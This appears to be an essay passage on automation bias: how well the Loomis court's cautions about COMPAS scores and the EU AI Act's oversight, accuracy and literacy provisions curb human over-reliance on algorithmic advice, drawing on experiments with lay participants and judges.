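This is a general warning with some detail. It gives no error rate and doesn't mention that judges might rely too heavily on a score. The accompanying orders, especially the one to give independent reasons, require more of judges than the warning does. Even so, a judge can find independent reasons for almost any sentence after deciding on it.

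Only the caution about minority offenders gives the direction of a possible error, and it doesn't give the size, so a judge who wants to correct for it has to guess. The comment in the *Harvard Law Review* cites an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, in which Black defendants who did not reoffend were wrongly labelled as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputes that analysis, but judges would still have learned more from a disputed number than from the word "questions".

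The caution about group data is accurate but easy to misread. Every prediction about a person, including a judge's prediction from experience, draws on how similar people have behaved. If 60 of every 100 people with a given score reoffend, then 60% is a reasonable estimate for the next person with that score, until the judge learns something that sets that person apart. The opinion contains a better warning, one that would tell a judge what to look for. It quotes the Department of Corrections as explaining that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence.

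### The judge who said the score made no difference

Loomis's judge had not received the five cautions, because the Supreme Court wrote them when it decided his appeal. The only caution in the report was the department's instruction that scores should not determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone. At sentencing, the judge listed the risk assessment among the reasons for refusing probation, but said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. The Supreme Court accepted this, concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight, and upheld the sentence.

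The judge may have been right, but had no better way of knowing than the law partner in Wilson and colleagues' example. A court that relies on judges' own accounts of what influenced them will therefore detect few cases of over-reliance.

Critics doubted from the start that the cautions would work. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who warned that people tend to "rely on automated decisions even when they suspect system malfunction". The *Harvard Law Review* comment gave three reasons for expecting the list to fail. First, the list doesn't convey how serious the criticisms are, so judges can't tell how far to discount a score. Second, most judges lack the knowledge to evaluate such a tool, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote that the court itself had struggled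 to understand COMPAS. Third, judges are under pressure to use the scores because legislatures and reformers recommend them and because numbers tend to carry more weight than an offender's own story.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds little evidence that oversight by judges corrects COMPAS's faults, though the court would not have allowed the program without it. On this view, the cautions eased the court's worries without reducing the harm, and may have made a questionable tool easier to accept.

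### Testing the court's warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court expected its cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give the scores. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested this on 878 Americans who had jury experience but were not judges. For each of fifty past cases, participants saw the program's prediction, estimated how likely the defendant was to reoffend, and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years.

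The court's warnings changed participants' estimates and their confidence. They did not change the bail decisions, and participants got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Engel and Grgić-Hlača then varied the experiment in several ways:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | Estimates and confidence changed, bail decisions did not |
| The same warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
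| Warnings plus the information that the predictions had low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| No decision by the participant before seeing the prediction | Bail decisions still unaffected |
| More cases involving violent crime | No change, whether the program predicted crime in general or violent crime |
| Feedback on outcomes and a reward for being right | A small effect, only weakly significant |
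| Feedback, reward and strong graphical warnings | People followed the advice less, but they did so when it was closer to the truth |

As in the trial on medical students, people had only two options, so they could change their minds a little without changing their decisions. Suppose someone refuses bail to any defendant they think more likely than not to reoffend, and their estimates for 50 defendants are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A warning that lowers every estimate by four points will change the decision for only about two defendants. But the decision is what matters to a defendant, and a warning that made judges less sure of a score without changing their rulings would not have done what the Wisconsin court wanted.

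The plain-language and low-accuracy versions are relevant to the *Harvard Law Review* comment's objections. If the problem was that people couldn't understand the cautions, or didn't know how much they mattered, simpler wording and a statement of low accuracy should have helped, but they made essentially no difference. However, the accuracy of the predictions is only one of the things the comment said judges should know, and telling people about it does not tell them how much larger the errors are for minority offenders.

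It is also not obvious that people should have changed their decisions after learning that the program was inaccurate, because ignoring it helps only if their own predictions are better. Researchers usually measure risk tools by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review that found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six tools used before trial, including COMPAS. These values are far from perfect, but people also predict crime badly, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the comparisons between human and machine predictions as mixed.

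A warning also has little effect if people barely use the advice. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, an earlier bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, found that the machine's advice had only a small effect on lay people's decisions. Kıyak and colleagues gave the same explanation for why the notice did not affect medical students, but it is more convincing here because the bail researchers had measured the effect of the advice separately.

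### Strong warnings and good advice

The most troubling result came from the graphical warnings, the only ones that clearly changed what people did. They led people to follow the advice less in cases where they would have done better to follow it. By the follow-or-ignore arithmetic, this is worse than ignoring the program at random, which would discard good and bad advice at the same rate.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača added the graphics to feedback and rewards, so their result doesn't show that graphical warnings alone would have had the same effect.

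Feedback may have contributed to the harm. In most of the experiments where feedback helped, an aid's mistake was obvious once someone pointed it out, such as a wrong label or a gauge that was actually normal. A prediction about reoffending can turn out wrong even when the program made no mistake. If a program correctly estimates that ten defendants each have a 40% chance of reoffending, about four of them will reoffend, and even the best possible yes-or-no predictions will be wrong about four times. A participant who learns the outcomes one case at a time will see these as failures of the program. If the screen also shows a dramatic warning, that participant may stop relying on a program that is doing as well as anyone could. This explanation is a guess that the experiment did not test.

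Real judges get even less useful feedback, because they rarely find out what would have happened if they had released someone they imprisoned. They also have nothing like the pump operator's gauge, since no instrument shows whether a person will commit a crime. The nearest substitute is facts about the offender that the program leaves out, and judges can disagree about what those facts mean.

### Would judges respond differently?

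The participants had jury experience, but judges decide bail, and the *Loomis* cautions were written for sentencing. A judge might read a warning from the state's highest court more carefully than a paid participant would. Judges also have legal training, must give reasons and can be overturned.

However, judges share many of the habits that make warnings fail. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022) surveys experiments in which judges let an irrelevant number pull their estimates towards it, neglected how common an event was when judging its probability, and struggled to disregard inadmissible evidence they had heard. Legal experiments have also tested cautions similar to those in *Loomis*. Explicitly stating the limits of an expert's findings had no measurable effect on how much people relied on those findings. In another experiment, people who heard an expert describe evidence as weak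 support for a claim treated it as evidence against the claim, which is the overcorrection that Wilson and Brekke described.

Judges can decide cases differently from lay people, though. In one experiment in Engel's survey, attitudes to political issues affected the legal decisions of lay people but not those of professional judges.

Evidence from real cases suggests that the Wisconsin court may have been guarding against the lesser danger. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. Judges often override the recommendations, and there is no good evidence on when their overrides improve matters. If judges already mostly disregard the scores, a warning that lowers their reliance further is unlikely to help much and could do harm. But the average effect could also be small because only a few judges follow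 the scores closely, as a few participants in the tissue task seem to have followed nearly every label, or because the scores usually match what the judge would have decided anyway.

An experiment with sitting judges could settle some of this. It would need judges willing to decide the same past cases with and without the advisement, and enough of them to detect a modest change. Engel's survey describes the obstacles to experiments in real courts: defendants' liberty is at stake, procedure is confidential, and a court that agrees to take part may lose interest before it has produced enough data.

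### What the AI Act requires

Wisconsin's warning applies to one program used in one kind of decision, while the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers a class of systems that it calls high-risk. These include systems for ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and helping courts apply the law to the facts of a case, as well as AI in products that already need an independent safety check under EU law, such as lifts and many medical devices.

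The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it at work. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and the employer whose recruiters use it is the deployer. The provisions that matter for automation bias are these:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
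|---|---|---|
| 4 | Provider and deployer | Take measures to support AI literacy among staff and others who use AI on their behalf |
| 13 | Provider | State in the instructions for use the accuracy that deployers can expect, how it was measured, and known circumstances that may affect it |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and supply it in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias |
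| 15 | Provider | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions, with the measures used |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

Article 14 describes automation bias as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system, particularly one that gives information or recommendations for decisions made by people. The passage appeared in the European Commission's first proposal for the Act in 2021, and *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI* describes it as an obligation to be aware of the bias. The final wording is narrower. It requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled" to remain aware of the bias, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, but doesn't require the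 overseers to be aware of it.

The EU rule therefore covers what the *Loomis* cautions left out. Its provision on awareness of automation bias corresponds to a bias instruction, and its accuracy figures are a form of error-rate disclosure. Article 13 also requires a description of circumstances that may affect accuracy, which could do more good than either because it comes closest to showing people where an aid goes wrong. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must also describe how the system performs for the specific groups of people on whom the deployer will use it. For a program like COMPAS, this would replace the vague caution about minority offenders with figures.

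The Act doesn't fix a single measure of accuracy for all systems, so a provider could declare a figure that is true but useless, like the 99.8% for the pump's warning light. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give an extreme example: if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will reoffend is more than 95% accurate.

The figures also have to reach the person making the decision. Instructions for use go to the deployer, which may file them with the purchasing department while a recruiter sees only a ranked list. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring the provider to enable the overseers themselves to understand the system's capacities and limitations. But the Act doesn't require an accuracy figure to appear on the screen where someone makes the decision.

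### New dates and a softer literacy duty

None of the duties specific to high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for the regulated products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) likewise lists the later deadlines first among the changes that companies should prepare for.

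The literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots that an employer's staff use. The original text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amendment kept the duty but weakened it. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), an article by a German platform for AI courses, organisations must still take measures to support the development of AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes the duty as kept in revised form.

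The change may matter less than it seems, because a duty to do something to one's best extent never guaranteed the result. But it does shift the emphasis from what staff know to what the organisation has done, so an employer could more easily comply by offering a course, whether or not staff learn much from it. Even a good course has limits, since the doctors in Pakistan who were misled by planted errors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI.

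### Is awareness enough?

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make the most detailed criticism of the Article 14 provision in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They argue that the provision puts responsibility in the wrong place, is hard to enforce and neglects the causes of automation bias.

The provider has to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls much of what causes it. An employer, for example, decides how many applications a recruiter must process in an hour, whether overruling the program requires a written justification, and who gets blamed when an overruled recommendation turns out to have been right. A software company can explain automation bias well and still have no influence on these decisions. The Act requires the deployer to supply competent and trained overseers, but not to reduce automation bias by changing how they work.

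Enforcement is difficult because awareness of automation bias is a state of mind. An inspector can check whether the instructions mention the bias, but can't easily check whether a recruiter still has it in mind six months later. The recruiter's decisions are also inconclusive. If the program is right 95% of the time, a recruiter who accepts nearly every recommendation may be biased or may be using a good tool sensibly. To tell which, an inspector would need to know what information the recruiter had in the cases where the program was wrong. Even then, a single accepted error proves little, because careful people make mistakes too.

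Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They question whether lawmakers should have regulated the risk of the bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. They propose that the harmonised standards, the technical documents that will spell out how to comply with the Act, should draw on research about automation bias. The practical requirements could then change as the evidence improved, which the Wisconsin court also wanted for its list of cautions.

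Earlier experiments support doubts about whether making people aware of automation bias is enough to prevent it. In simulated diagnosis, a notice reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and student flight crews still followed many wrong directives after a lesson on automation bias. The AI Act's provision will probably do no better if providers only add a paragraph to the manual.

The Act's defenders can reply that Article 14 requires more than awareness of automation bias. The same paragraph requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.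 Deployers must also give overseers training and the authority to act.

The EU AI Act's two-person rule doesn't depend on anyone remembering a warning. Having two people confirm a match separately may also work better than having them keep watch together, as Skitka's two-person crews did, although two people who both trust the system could still confirm the same wrong match.

The reply is weaker for the rest of the list. The power to overrule a system is useless to someone who hasn't noticed that it is wrong. The student pilots had that power, since they could press a different button at any time. Understanding a system's limitations helps more, but only if the overseer also has something to check the output against, which no item on the list expressly requires. A recruiter who can open an applicant's file can discover that the program has misread a qualification, but one who sees only a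 score has no way to find the mistake, even with authority, training and awareness.

*Judges-in-the-loop?* considers judges who review each output of a high-risk system and decide whether to defer to it. Under the Act, these judges would be the system's overseers, and the court that deploys it would have to ensure that they had the training and support they needed. European judges would be entitled to much more than Loomis's judge received, including accuracy figures and an explanation of the system's limits. But they would still be comparing a number with their own impression of the offender, and would seldom learn which had been right.

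Regulators could ask for more under the opening words of Article 14, which require that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". A provider could demonstrate this by giving typical overseers a set of cases that includes known errors, then counting how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, but it doesn't explicitly call for this kind of test. Whether providers have to run one will depend on the standards and on how regulators interpret "effectively".
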